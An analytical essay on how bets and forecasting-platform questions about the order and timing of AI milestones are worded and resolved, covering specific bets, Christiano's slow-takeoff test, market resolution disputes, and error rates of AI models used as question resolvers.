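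Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, both more than two years before the deadline. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, because the terms required more than 80% in every MMLU subject and he doubted that GPT-4, which had just averaged 86.4%, had met that standard. He conceded because he expected to lose eventually, didn't want to win on a technicality, and didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. One reader had already suggested that a £900 million British supercomputer might satisfy the billion-dollar condition, and Barnett had to explain that the sum referred to the cost of a single training run, not of the machine. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the option to return it if the bet would have turned out the other way.

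A concession shows when a bettor lost confidence, so its date can't be used as the date the capability arrived. Manifold's market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet* still gave the two men an 8% chance of winning on the written terms in February 2025, long after both had paid.

Barnett has described the mistakes behind his bet. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a hard test and on a best published score of 6.9%. After Google's Minerva scored above 50% in the summer of 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many needed only a routine calculation (about 80%, by his later estimate). He also realised that the 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning by 2026 to about 50%.

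Barnett went back through the other items and stood by only the one about a dishwashing robot. Guessing alone earns 25% on MMLU, and incorrect programs could pass the checks in APPS. Spending on training would reach the threshold if it continued its trend, and the 100,000 miles in the driving item is less than most drivers cover in a lifetime. A later commenter noticed that AI had by then passed all the benchmark and mathematics items but neither of the two "real world" ones. Barnett was surprised that so few people had wanted to bet against him, but he suspected that few had looked at the tests.

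Barnett and Besiroglu offered the bet in reply to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Readers objected at the time that someone could believe the post and still sensibly turn down both the 2026 and 2030 bets. The bets made sense only to someone who gave at least two of the seven events more than a 50% chance by 2026, or more than 75% by 2030. Barnett's side of the 2030 bet was profitable if he had more than a 25% chance of winning, and he said he expected to lose it. So the offer didn't contradict the post, and neither man's loss proves the post right.

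Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% probability should give the milestones a much higher one. He wrote that he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. His critics answered that an AI could take over the world without being able to wash a dish or drive a car. The original poster gave the example of an AI that is extremely good at writing software but has only a modest grasp of the physical world. The two sides disagreed about the order in which capabilities would arrive, and a bet on whether the dishwashing robot would come before a defined level of AI research ability would have tested this better than a count of seven items.

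The bet also had little bearing on what Barnett cared about most. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he put his median for AI that transforms the world economy at 2047, with regulation as one likely cause of delay. In the discussion of the bet, he said that his median for an AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected a long gap between the two, though it had shrunk from about 40 years to 22.

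Another potential taker asked for a clause voiding the bet if the major companies deliberately slowed down. When someone asked whether the months OpenAI had just spent testing GPT-4 before release would count, the potential taker didn't know. A forecast about the order of capabilities that is void in the event of a "slowdown" will need a better definition of that term.

### Feasible, if the panel agrees

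Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, based their bet on human judgement, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu had used benchmarks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. They add in a footnote that each will donate his sum whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake.

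The two bettors expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, which are following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. They expect experts to manage two more, which are writing legal briefs without made-up cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four tasks are producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI completes all six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of these four to win.

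A panel chosen by both men will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The panel can count a task that no AI company has demonstrated, including one that nobody has tried because there was no money in it. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They can also consider how general the systems are, since ten completely separate systems wouldn't satisfy the bet.

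Judging whether a task was feasible by a deadline avoids one of the Olympiad's problems, that a capability could exist but not count because nobody had entered the right system in time. But judges may have to rule on systems that nobody has built. Their ruling also doesn't establish when the capability arrived, which a claim about order needs. If a panel decides in 2028 that a task was feasible by December 2027, the decision doesn't show whether it became feasible that month or two years earlier.

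The two men have since tightened some of the wording. Obituaries must now match the length and quality of those in the New York Times. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proofs task, they suggested testing the system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to succeed on all of them. The papers may quote only results that are in existing libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that the system can reach by reading at most N further pages, where N is "TBA".

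At these odds, Brundage should want to be more than 91% confident. Soon after the announcement, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%. Its forecasters were hopeful about individual tasks over a longer period, with a 99% chance that AI would answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030 and 90% for the proofs. Alexander, quoted on a wiki page called *Miles Brundage*, thought Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. Marcus could publicly dismiss AI as mostly hype, he argued, and still claim victory if it made a Nobel-quality discovery but couldn't quite write the prize-winning book. (Missing the book alone wouldn't lose the bet, but missing any three tasks would.)

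Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor judged him correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, and thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task. As of December 2026, the bet has a year left. The mathematical results of 2026 make the proofs task look much closer. For discoveries, the judges would have to decide whether the Navier–Stokes result involved "little or no human involvement", since mathematicians directed the agents that settled the problem. Marcus's view hasn't softened, and Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he told a conference in Dubai in December that AGI won't arrive in 2027.

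### A full written contract

The growth bet between Moll, MacAskill and their allies is the best drafted of the five. The parties agreed on it in public posts over about two days in August 2026. Moll then put the terms into one document with links to the posts where each clause first appeared.

The contract specifies the exact data series, including its code, for real gross domestic product per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Growth counts only against the earlier peak, so the rebound from a recession can't decide the bet. If output fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 98 within a year, it would have grown by 15.3%, but Americans would be no richer than before the recession. Another clause restricts "per person" to human beings, in case official statistics ever count AI systems as part of the population.

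Official figures change as better data come in, so the contract specifies which release settles the bet. This is normally the first release to show a qualifying quarter, but if the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides use the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. If no quarter has qualified when the bureau first publishes a figure for the end of 2033, the other side wins.

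The five people have made three separate bets, each between two of them, so a default on one doesn't cancel the others. But Moll's ally, Andrew Ho, is in two of the bets and owes $200,000 if the fast-growth side wins, so if he refused to pay, two winners would not get their money. If MacAskill wins, Moll sends the money to a charity working on AI safety or related risks, within a range the contract describes.

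The contract still has gaps. The parties will choose a neutral arbiter only if they need one, and agreeing on one will be harder once they disagree about who has won. The contract also doesn't name another source for the human population if the bureau were to start counting AI systems. The rule for close calls can produce odd results. If the third estimate for a quarter is 14.4%, a revision to 15.2% a year later wouldn't count, because it falls in the range where the third estimate determines the result, but a revision to 15.6% would.

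None of this seems likely to matter for a yes-or-no bet with a 2033 deadline. A forecast about order that used the same milestone would also need to specify whether the arrival date is the quarter in which output grew or the day the bureau published the figure. The two are at least a month apart, and further apart if the forecast is resolved using the third estimate.

### How much five bets can show

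These bets are most useful as evidence about wording, because two reasonable readings can date the same milestone years apart even when everyone agrees on what the AI systems did. Suppose someone had written in June 2022 that passing Vitor's image test would not precede Olympiad gold by more than 24 months. The claim is false under Alexander's grading of September 2022, which puts the images 34 months before the gold medals of July 2025, but true under Gwern's ruling of June 2025, which puts them seven weeks before. If gold had to meet the Grand Challenge's rule about releasing the system first, the July results wouldn't have settled the claim at all.

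These bets are much weaker evidence about who forecasts AI well. The side that expected faster progress won all three settled bets, but the bets were not independent. Barnett and Besiroglu's list includes Olympiad gold under Christiano's own criteria, so one event counts towards two of the bets, and all three depended on the same few years of improvement in large AI models. By contrast, Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated had overestimated AI, and warned that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking short-term predictions.

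Five bets also can't show how often wording fails, because bets that end in a quarrel get more attention than bets the loser quietly pays, and the people in these bets belong to a small circle. Marcus disputed Alexander's victory, Alexander criticised Marcus's terms, and Barnett also has bets with Hanson and Caplan. Most of them had thought about AI for years and had readers eager to find loopholes before the deadline. A question writer without those advantages will probably miss more loopholes.

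## How forecasting platforms have written questions about order

A question on a forecasting platform has to be clear to hundreds of people who, unlike two bettors, had no chance to negotiate its wording. One of the best-known questions about order began as a sentence in a February 2018 blog post, where Christiano proposed a test for a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years rather than days. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles in a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

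Five weeks later his sentence became the Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). Forecasters can change their answers until 1 January 2030, and the question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2050. In April 2025 they gave the claim a 57% chance, with the middle half of forecasts between 40% and 65%, and in October the chance was still 57%.

### Doublings inside doublings

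The word "before" causes difficulty because every one-year interval lies inside a four-year one. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year for a long time and then doubles in twelve months. The four years ending with that doubling also include three years of ordinary growth, so monthly figures would show output at twice its level of four years earlier by the eleventh month, one month before the one-year doubling was complete. If the resolver compares completion dates, the takeoff counts as slow even though it was sudden. Yearly figures hide the problem because both doublings first appear in the same year's figure, so neither comes before the other.

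AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* uses a stricter reading, in which the longer doubling has to finish before the shorter one begins. Under this reading, whether the claim is true depends on growth in the years before the explosion. If growth runs at 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in successive years and then hits 100%, output has already doubled over the first four years and the claim is true. If growth runs at 3%, 5%, 15% and 40% before hitting 100%, output has risen by only 74% over the first four years and the claim is false, even though the economy had noticeably sped up.

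Christiano expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The title of Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) compares when the two doublings complete, and here even yearly figures don't help. If one year of 65% growth follows seven years of 3% growth, it completes an eight-year doubling. Another year of 22% growth then completes a two-year doubling. On a literal reading the answer is yes, although nothing unusual happened before the boom. The question's 45 forecasters put the probability of yes at 61%.

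AI Impacts also checked the pattern against estimates of world output through history, looking for any time when output doubled in n years without having first doubled in 4n years or fewer. It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or fewer. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC with no earlier doubling in 24,000 years or fewer, though the records are very sparse. The doubling in the three centuries after 1300 only just fits the pattern, because output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

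That is a good record for gradual change, but one of the two exceptions coincides with the beginning of agriculture, the sort of transition people have in mind when they say AI will transform the economy. The figures are also shaky, since AI Impacts added a note in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the analysis was "temporarily wrong".

### Is output the right thing to measure?

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and keeps accelerating, it barely affects the total until AI is close to transformative, so decades of steady technical progress look like a sudden jump in output.

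Christiano replied with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is AI output plus human output, with human output fixed at 1. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is just short of a doubling, and any growth in human output would be enough to meet the test. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is 0.5, and the total has risen by only about 50% over the previous four years, which fails the test. The result therefore depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year.

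At the time, Christiano thought it was growing faster than that. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but put nearly all of this on cases close to the boundary. He expected some things to slow the takeoff, such as the time needed to build computers and the fact that people and AI produce more together than separately. He also thought it might go faster, for instance if AI companies put most of their AI labour into AI research. He concluded that some ways of measuring output would probably show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending on how they value that research.

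This answers the objection about the shape of the curve, but it makes the question awkward to resolve. Ordinary price indexes add to the difficulty. Once AI has made half of a fixed basket of goods ten times cheaper, making that half 10,000 times cheaper hardly changes the cost of the basket, because the other half already accounts for nearly all of it. The resolver has to name a data source in advance, and that choice may therefore determine the answer.

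Economic output may also rise too late to serve as a warning. Building factories and getting products adopted takes years, whereas using the same AI for political or military purposes might not. People who worry about losing control of AI want to know whether they'll get a warning first, and the only kind Christiano's test covers is a doubling of the world economy.

### A gap that can be negative

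The Metaculus question about the signed gap between AGI and a 25% jump in world output opened in May 2021. In March 2025, the median forecast was 4.16 years, with a quarter of the probability below −1.47 years and a quarter above 15 years.

The scale runs from −50 to 50 years and is open at both ends, with 4.9% of forecasters' probability below the lower bound and 5.7% above the upper. The open ends cover gaps longer than 50 years, as well as the infinite gap that results if one milestone arrives and the other never does. The scale has no place for the chance that neither arrives. Forecasting closes in 2050, but the question is scheduled to resolve in 2200, so resolvers could observe a full 50-year gap even if the first milestone came as late as 2150.

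Assuming that positive numbers mean AGI comes first, this one forecast gives a 75% chance that AGI will not precede the jump by more than 15 years. Barnett's similar question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, covers a jump of 30% or more in any of the 15 years after human-level AI, and its 165 forecasters gave it only 57%. The higher threshold explains some of the difference. Another reason is that a jump before AGI makes the order claim true but doesn't count toward Barnett's question. On the other hand, Barnett's question counts a jump in any of the 15 years, even if there was an earlier one, while the gap question counts only the first. Because of these differences, the 57% can't be used as a forecast about order.

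### A reference date that comes later

Manifold has a market on which events will happen before AGI, defined as a score above 95% on the published scale. The market closes in 2035. In November 2025 its highest price was 64%, for an AI that scores above 45% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The reference date is the release of a system "eventually judged" to be above 95%, so nobody can identify that date until the system has been judged.

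Suppose such a system comes out on 1 March, and evaluators announce its score on 20 August. If US unemployment passes 10% in May, the unemployment option resolves No, because the reference date was 1 March. Traders who bought that option in April did so after the reference date had passed. But if the evaluators take until October, they miss the six-month limit and the system no longer counts. The reference date then moves to the release of some later system, and the unemployment option resolves Yes because the grading was slower, even though the two events happened in the same order.

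Dating a capability from its release still seems better than dating it from the score, which would make every milestone depend on how soon evaluators test the model. The six-month limit is the weaker part. A writer could keep the release date and give evaluators several years, though the question would then resolve later. For some events whose timing is unknown, Metaculus advises writers to close the question retroactively, shortly before the event. Here that would remove the forecasts people made between the release and the announcement.

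### Four answers to "neither happened"

Manifold's list ends with a short fallback rule that an option resolves No "otherwise". One option is that US growth will exceed 6% for two quarters in a row, mainly because of AI. Traders priced it at 34%, but a reader can't tell how much of their doubt is about whether such growth will ever happen and how much is about whether it will come before AGI.

A question can also resolve to an even split if neither event happens by the deadline. Struct's *Will Jesus Christ return before GTA VI?* lists a market, with $11.4 million of trading and about 15,000 traders, on whether the Second Coming would occur before the release of Grand Theft Auto VI. If neither occurred by 31 July 2026, the market was to resolve "50-50", which pays half a dollar on each one-dollar share. A "Yes" share was therefore worth at least 50 cents to anyone sure that the game would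 miss the deadline, even if they gave the Second Coming no chance. Chapman and Landrum (2026) report in *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ sets record with $3.79B in first-day retail sales* that the game came out on 19 November.

The same terms would work badly for a real race. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, eleven weeks before the game, but people who predicted that order would have received 50 cents per share, the same as people who predicted the opposite.

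(One clause in those terms turned out to be well judged. The market defined release as availability "for purchase or download", but excluded any availability before the official date. Rockstar, the game's maker, sold 32.5 million copies in advance, and PlayStation let buyers download the game nine days early.)

A fourth approach is to resolve a question to its writer's own probability. *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?*, a market on Manifold, does this if nobody reports a success and no negative result comes out in the last quarter of 2025. It then resolves to the author's credence that one engineer could have done it with an existing model in four months. This gives a usable answer when a capability exists but nobody has demonstrated it, but it also makes traders partly forecast what one person will think. One trader soon asked whether fine-tuning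 was allowed, and another pointed out that a clause about "at least 50% of the questions" made no sense for an average. The author promised not to trade. Metaculus wouldn't accept a fallback to the writer's credence, because it doesn't let question writers resolve their own questions.

In the earlier example about a missing X, the forecaster gave a 30% chance that arrivals would make the claim true, 20% that they would make it false, and 50% that neither milestone would arrive. Here is what that person should forecast under each fallback, first with those probabilities and then if they become more sceptical and raise "neither" to 80% while keeping the other two in the same proportion.

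| If neither arrives, the claim | "Neither" at 50% | "Neither" at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| resolves No | 30% | 12% |
| is annulled | 60% | 60% |
| resolves 50-50 | 55% | 52% |
| resolves to the author's probability, expected to be 80% | 70% | 76% |

The forecaster's view about order is the same in every cell, but only annulment keeps the forecast fixed as doubts about arrival grow. The even split pulls every forecast towards 50%, so a price of 52% could come from somebody with no idea which capability will arrive first or from somebody nearly certain that neither will arrive. Readers who know the chance of "neither" can recover the view about order by subtracting half of that chance from the price, then dividing by the chance that at least one capability arrives. In the first column, (55 − 25) / 50 gives 60%.

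Christiano's doubling claim has the same gap, since its headline doesn't cover the case where output hasn't doubled at either speed by 2050. A related Metaculus question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020), is about whether any four-year doubling will happen before 2050. It was at 34.4% in December 2024 and 43% in October 2025. If "neither by 2050" meant No, the order claim could be true only if such a doubling happened, so its probability couldn't exceed 43%. It stood at 57%, so the crowd can't sensibly be assuming that "neither by 2050" means No.

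Forecasters may be treating the order question as void if no doubling occurs, or they may be ignoring the 2050 date. The two questions may also have drawn different people, since one had 222 forecasters and the other 92. (A similar explanation is possible for the 57- and 26-month gaps between weak and general AI.) If forecasters are treating the order question as void without a doubling, the two forecasts together imply about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 and an 18% chance of a fast one. The 43% covers both because a one-year doubling nearly always produces a four-year doubling as well.

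Market prices for distant events are also distorted because bets tie up money until the market ends. *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) explains this using a market that runs to the end of 2026, where "Yes" traded between 1% and 4% for most of the year. Someone who buys "No" at 97 cents can gain at most 3 cents, while US Treasury bills pay about 4% a year with less risk. The effect compounds for an order claim that could take ten years to resolve. Someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay at most 68 cents for a share that is certain to pay a dollar in ten years, so an impossible event could trade at 32% unless the platform pays interest on the stakes.

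### House rules that fit order claims badly

Metaculus reviews questions before they open, and according to its *Question Approval Checklist*, reviewers want absolute dates, such as "September 26, 2021", rather than relative ones. An order claim with a margin can't fully meet this standard, because the deadline for Y depends on when X arrives. The writer can at least give the final dates for X and Y in absolute form.

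Metaculus discourages defining an order question by linking to two existing questions and asking which will resolve yes first, because linking hides complexity and people reread the terms more carefully when the writer copies them out. It also normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That limit is tight for an order question, which requires staff to check two milestones and establish two dates, so both milestones need sources that publish dates.

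Metaculus also assumes that a named source is only a way to find the true answer, unless the question writer stresses otherwise. For Christiano's claim, this assumption would let a resolver correct an official output series that everyone agreed was wrong. The assumption wouldn't help if economists disagreed about how to value what AI produces.

### Ways an order question fails

*Best practices for question writing* lists six common failures. The simplest is ambiguity, and its example is the term "AGI". Someone who forecast in 2025 that AGI would arrive before a 25% jump in world output might have claimed a win in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).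 One weakly written market, *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved* will US output double, counts from a "widely recognized, public declaration" of AGI or of a passed Turing test, and Brockman's remark might or might not be one. Metaculus tells writers to avoid milestones that depend on a person using particular words, because people under pressure choose vague words.

A question can use clear terms and still be underspecified if its criteria leave out something that could easily happen. "The release of GPT-6" could refer to more than one date, because OpenAI launched the model first for selected organisations and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users in the following days, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* (2026). A rival milestone reached between those dates would come after one release and before the other. The robot-factory claim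 has a larger gap of this kind. Robots might be able to run an old plant that makes simple chips years before they can run one that makes the most advanced chips.

A question resolves spuriously when an event satisfies its wording but has nothing to do with what the writer meant. The guide's example is a question about deadly incidents in the contested South China Sea, which could be settled by a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat. If a war cut world output by 55% and reconstruction then doubled it over four years, Christiano's claim would be literally true, even though AI had played no part and output was still 10% below its old level. The gap question avoids this by requiring output to be 25% higher than in every previous year.

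The failure most likely to spoil a claim about capabilities is what the guide calls a trivial pathway, where the answer depends on something less interesting than the difficulty of the task. Its example is a question about when an AI will be superhuman at the game Angry Birds. Few people were entering the yearly competition, and performance had declined in some years, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone with money would make the effort. The robot-factory claim could fail in the same way. Suppose AI matches the best research engineers in 2028, and by 2029 robots could run a chip factory, but no owner will risk a factory worth billions to try it until 2031. The claim that the first will not precede the second by more than 24 months is then false, which makes robotics look harder than it was. The writer could choose a milestone that companies have a commercial reason to attempt,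 though this may change the subject. Alternatively, a panel could judge whether the task was feasible, though this makes the date harder to fix.

The market on US output has a trivial pathway too, because it measures output in current dollars. Inflation of a little over 7% a year would double the figure in ten years with no real growth.

Its parameters are also badly chosen. The options run from one year to ten, but US output in current dollars has historically taken 15 to 20 years to double, so at the usual pace none of them would be right. The options were priced almost equally, at 8% to 11% each. The guide recommends setting free parameters to maximise uncertainty, which is sensible for a single forecast but can mislead when the aim is to separate two views. In the earlier bell-curve example, forecasters who disagreed about how closely two arrival dates move together both gave a six-month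 margin exactly 50%. Although uncertainty is highest at that margin, a 12-month margin would be more useful for separating their views because their forecasts differed there.

The last failure on the list is a question that rewards people for something other than honest forecasting. The guide mainly discusses scores, but money can create the same problem. In February 2026 the price of "Yes" in the market on Christ's return rose from under 2% to about 4%. Parry cites an explanation from the technology site Gizmodo that a second market had opened on whether the first would trade above 5%. Anyone holding "Yes" in the second market had a reason to spend money pushing up the price in the first. Traders could similarly manipulate an order claim that resolves by a market price or a poll.

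Questions about milestones that a few people control are even riskier. If a large market depended on which of two companies would release a model first, an employee who had bet on it could profit by delaying a launch for a week or cutting safety tests short. Metaculus generally refuses questions that would motivate someone to do something illegal or harmful if the stakes were high enough, but it makes exceptions for subjects of wide public interest.

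## Who decides the outcome, and how decisions have been disputed

Someone has to decide how even a well-written question resolves, and two resolvers can disagree about an event that millions of people watched. During the Super Bowl half-time show in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics among other guests, without a microphone. Traders on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for bets on events, had put more than $47 million into a market on who would perform. A similar market on Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, had drawn more than $10 million. Polymarket counted her presence as a performance and resolved "Yes", according to the law firm Steptoe. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, which gave "Yes" holders 26 cents and "No" holders 74.

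Someone who had foreseen every step of the dance still couldn't have predicted both payouts without also knowing the resolvers.

### Documents, staff and judges

A named public document is the easiest way to resolve a forecast. Robinhood's *Best AI in Jan 2026*, a contract on a trading app, paid out on whichever model ranked first on the LM Arena leaderboard on 31 January with one setting switched off. Ties went to the model with the higher score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Anyone could check the answer in a minute, and there was no judge to lobby. But the contract was titled "Best AI" and measured only rank on one website, which may not exist in ten years.

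The document used to settle a forecast can also lack the needed information or be wrong. Traders on TradeSports, an early exchange, bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. It did, but the terms required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment, so the bet resolved No. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract about territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome.

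Platform staff can deal with surprises like these. Metaculus replaces a defunct or inadequate source with an equivalent one, unless the terms forbid it. At Kalshi, a team checks outcomes against named sources and a committee handles ambiguous cases, according to Kota (2026) in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Staff are fast and can treat similar questions alike, and users know whom to complain to. But staff can also make mistakes. Kalshi wrongly settled some bets on how many games American football teams would win, and it paid the winners in full only after a public complaint had drawn more than a million views, according to *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*. For AI milestones, the bigger problem is expertise, because someone who can look up a football result may not be able to tell whether robots really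 ran a chip factory without help.

Metaculus uses councils for important questions, and a council can be one person or a group. A single expert can weigh evidence that no document contains, and forecasters can ask in advance how the expert would rule on a hypothetical case. But forecasters have to predict the judge as well as the technology, as the traders on Alexander's image bet discovered. A panel reduces the effect of one person's quirks but takes longer. Both arrangements work less well for distant milestones, because Metaculus may replace a council member who is unavailable. Someone forecasting a milestone in 2036 could be relying on a judge nobody has chosen yet. Many of the people best qualified to judge AI milestones have argued about them in public for years or work for AI companies.

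### Votes by token holders

Polymarket uses UMA to decide outcomes, a system in which anyone can propose an answer by putting up a deposit. Others then have between two hours and two days to challenge it. Kota reports that they challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. If a dispute persists, people who own UMA's digital token vote on it, which takes another two to four days. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

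This system costs little to run in easy cases, its record is public, and no company can quietly change an answer. Its designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than anyone could gain by doing so.

The Wall Street Journal found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputes, according to The Defiant's coverage of an $85 million dispute over a company's bitcoin sale. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that some voters had also bet on the markets they were ruling on. Even voters with no bet have a reason to vote the way they expect the majority to, because voters in the minority are penalized.

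One such vote decided whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit before July 2025. After more than $200 million in trading, the token holders ruled that the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he had worn to a NATO summit were not a suit. A vote can end such an argument, but it seems a poor way to find out whether an AI system did a piece of research "independently".

### AI models as resolvers

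FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, has published the most useful figures on how often questions and resolvers fail. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, it had AI agents write 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents checked each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it. The company removed questions that failed these checks, along with duplicates, which left 1,499 due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved them. They disagreed on 131, and an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on those.

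An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that three needed to be annulled. The agents had made four errors: two wrong answers and two missed annulments.

| | Found in 100 questions | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need annulling | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Resolver errors | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

(The estimates are slightly higher than 3% and 4% because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely.)

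Metaculus has annulled roughly 8% of its questions, so FutureSearch concludes that its machine-written questions match or beat human ones. "Match" is the safer claim, because 8% lies inside the interval. A separate group of expert forecasters rejected 12 of 149 machine-written questions (also 8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

All three questions that needed annulling failed because of their data source. A US government shutdown interrupted the data for one, and the other two named sources that didn't publish the required figures. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled nothing. They tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the question's terms allowed the source. They also had trouble with searchable databases and with events that didn't happen, since a lack of news is weak evidence that something didn't happen if newspapers wouldn't have covered it anyway.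 For one question, about whether a government page had listed certain grants within a set period, Opus found archived copies of the page in some runs, while Gemini resolved the question based on a recent "last updated" note.

Using several models instead of one improves accuracy only a little. Kota had three inexpensive models resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same search results. The best model was right 82.4% of the time, and a weighted vote of all three was right 83.4% of the time. Always answering No would have scored 59%. If all three had been as accurate as the best and had made unrelated mistakes, a simple majority would have been right about 92% of the time, but they tended to fail on the same questions. Letting them debate reduced accuracy to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to the answers of models that were confident and wrong.

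When the models were unanimous and confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time, which implies only about 71% accuracy on the rest. Kota suggests letting machines settle the unanimous cases and sending the others to people. That seems right, even though newer models would surely score higher.

AI models also do fairly well on cases that have already been disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best one matched the final ruling in 89.6% of them. This measures agreement with the token holders, so a model gets credit for matching a bad ruling. Wen and colleagues also had models read the rules of markets and predict which ones would end in a dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They infer that clear wording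 doesn't determine whether a market is disputed. The models may just have been bad at spotting unclear wording. Either way, a question writer shouldn't expect a model's approval to prevent a dispute.

### From three months to ten years

These results come from FutureSearch questions that lasted less than three months and covered topics like regulation, markets, court cases and hurricanes, not from questions like "Will robots be able to run a chip factory by 2036?" Two of the three failures were present from the start, so they wouldn't become more common on longer questions. The third, the government shutdown, is a kind of failure that becomes more likely the longer a question runs. If 1% of sources fail in each quarter, about a third will have failed after ten years. A claim about order needs two sources, and the chance that at least one fails would be about 55%. One failure in 100 questions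 is very little evidence for that quarterly rate, and a good fallback clause would allow many of the affected questions to be resolved anyway. Still, an annulment rate of 4% is probably much too low for a claim with two milestones and a ten-year horizon.

The 8% figure for Metaculus may also be too optimistic, because the questions that take longest to resolve are the least likely to be in the record yet.

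The 4.9% error rate is also limited because it covers only yes-or-no answers, whereas an order claim with a margin needs dates. Resolving an order claim consists mostly of reasoning about time, including whether a piece of evidence comes from before or after an event. Kota notes that developers of two existing AI resolvers identified this kind of reasoning as their main bottleneck.

### A medal and an Atari game

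The Loebner Prize was a contest for programs that could pass as human in conversation, with a silver medal for fooling the judges in text. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. It resolved as ambiguous 33 days after it opened. The contest had last run in 2019, so there was probably no medal left to win. (Metaculus had no separate "annulled" verdict until 2023.)

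The medal lives on in a much more popular question, about the first "weakly general" AI. It requires one unified system that can pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal
- the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at the level of the 75th percentile and from images of the pages
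- *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, in which it must explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the standard controls

Because the terms require a test "of the type", the question remained resolvable after the contest ended, but someone now has to decide what counts as that type. Metaculus' administrators read it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this reading makes the test the hardest of the four.

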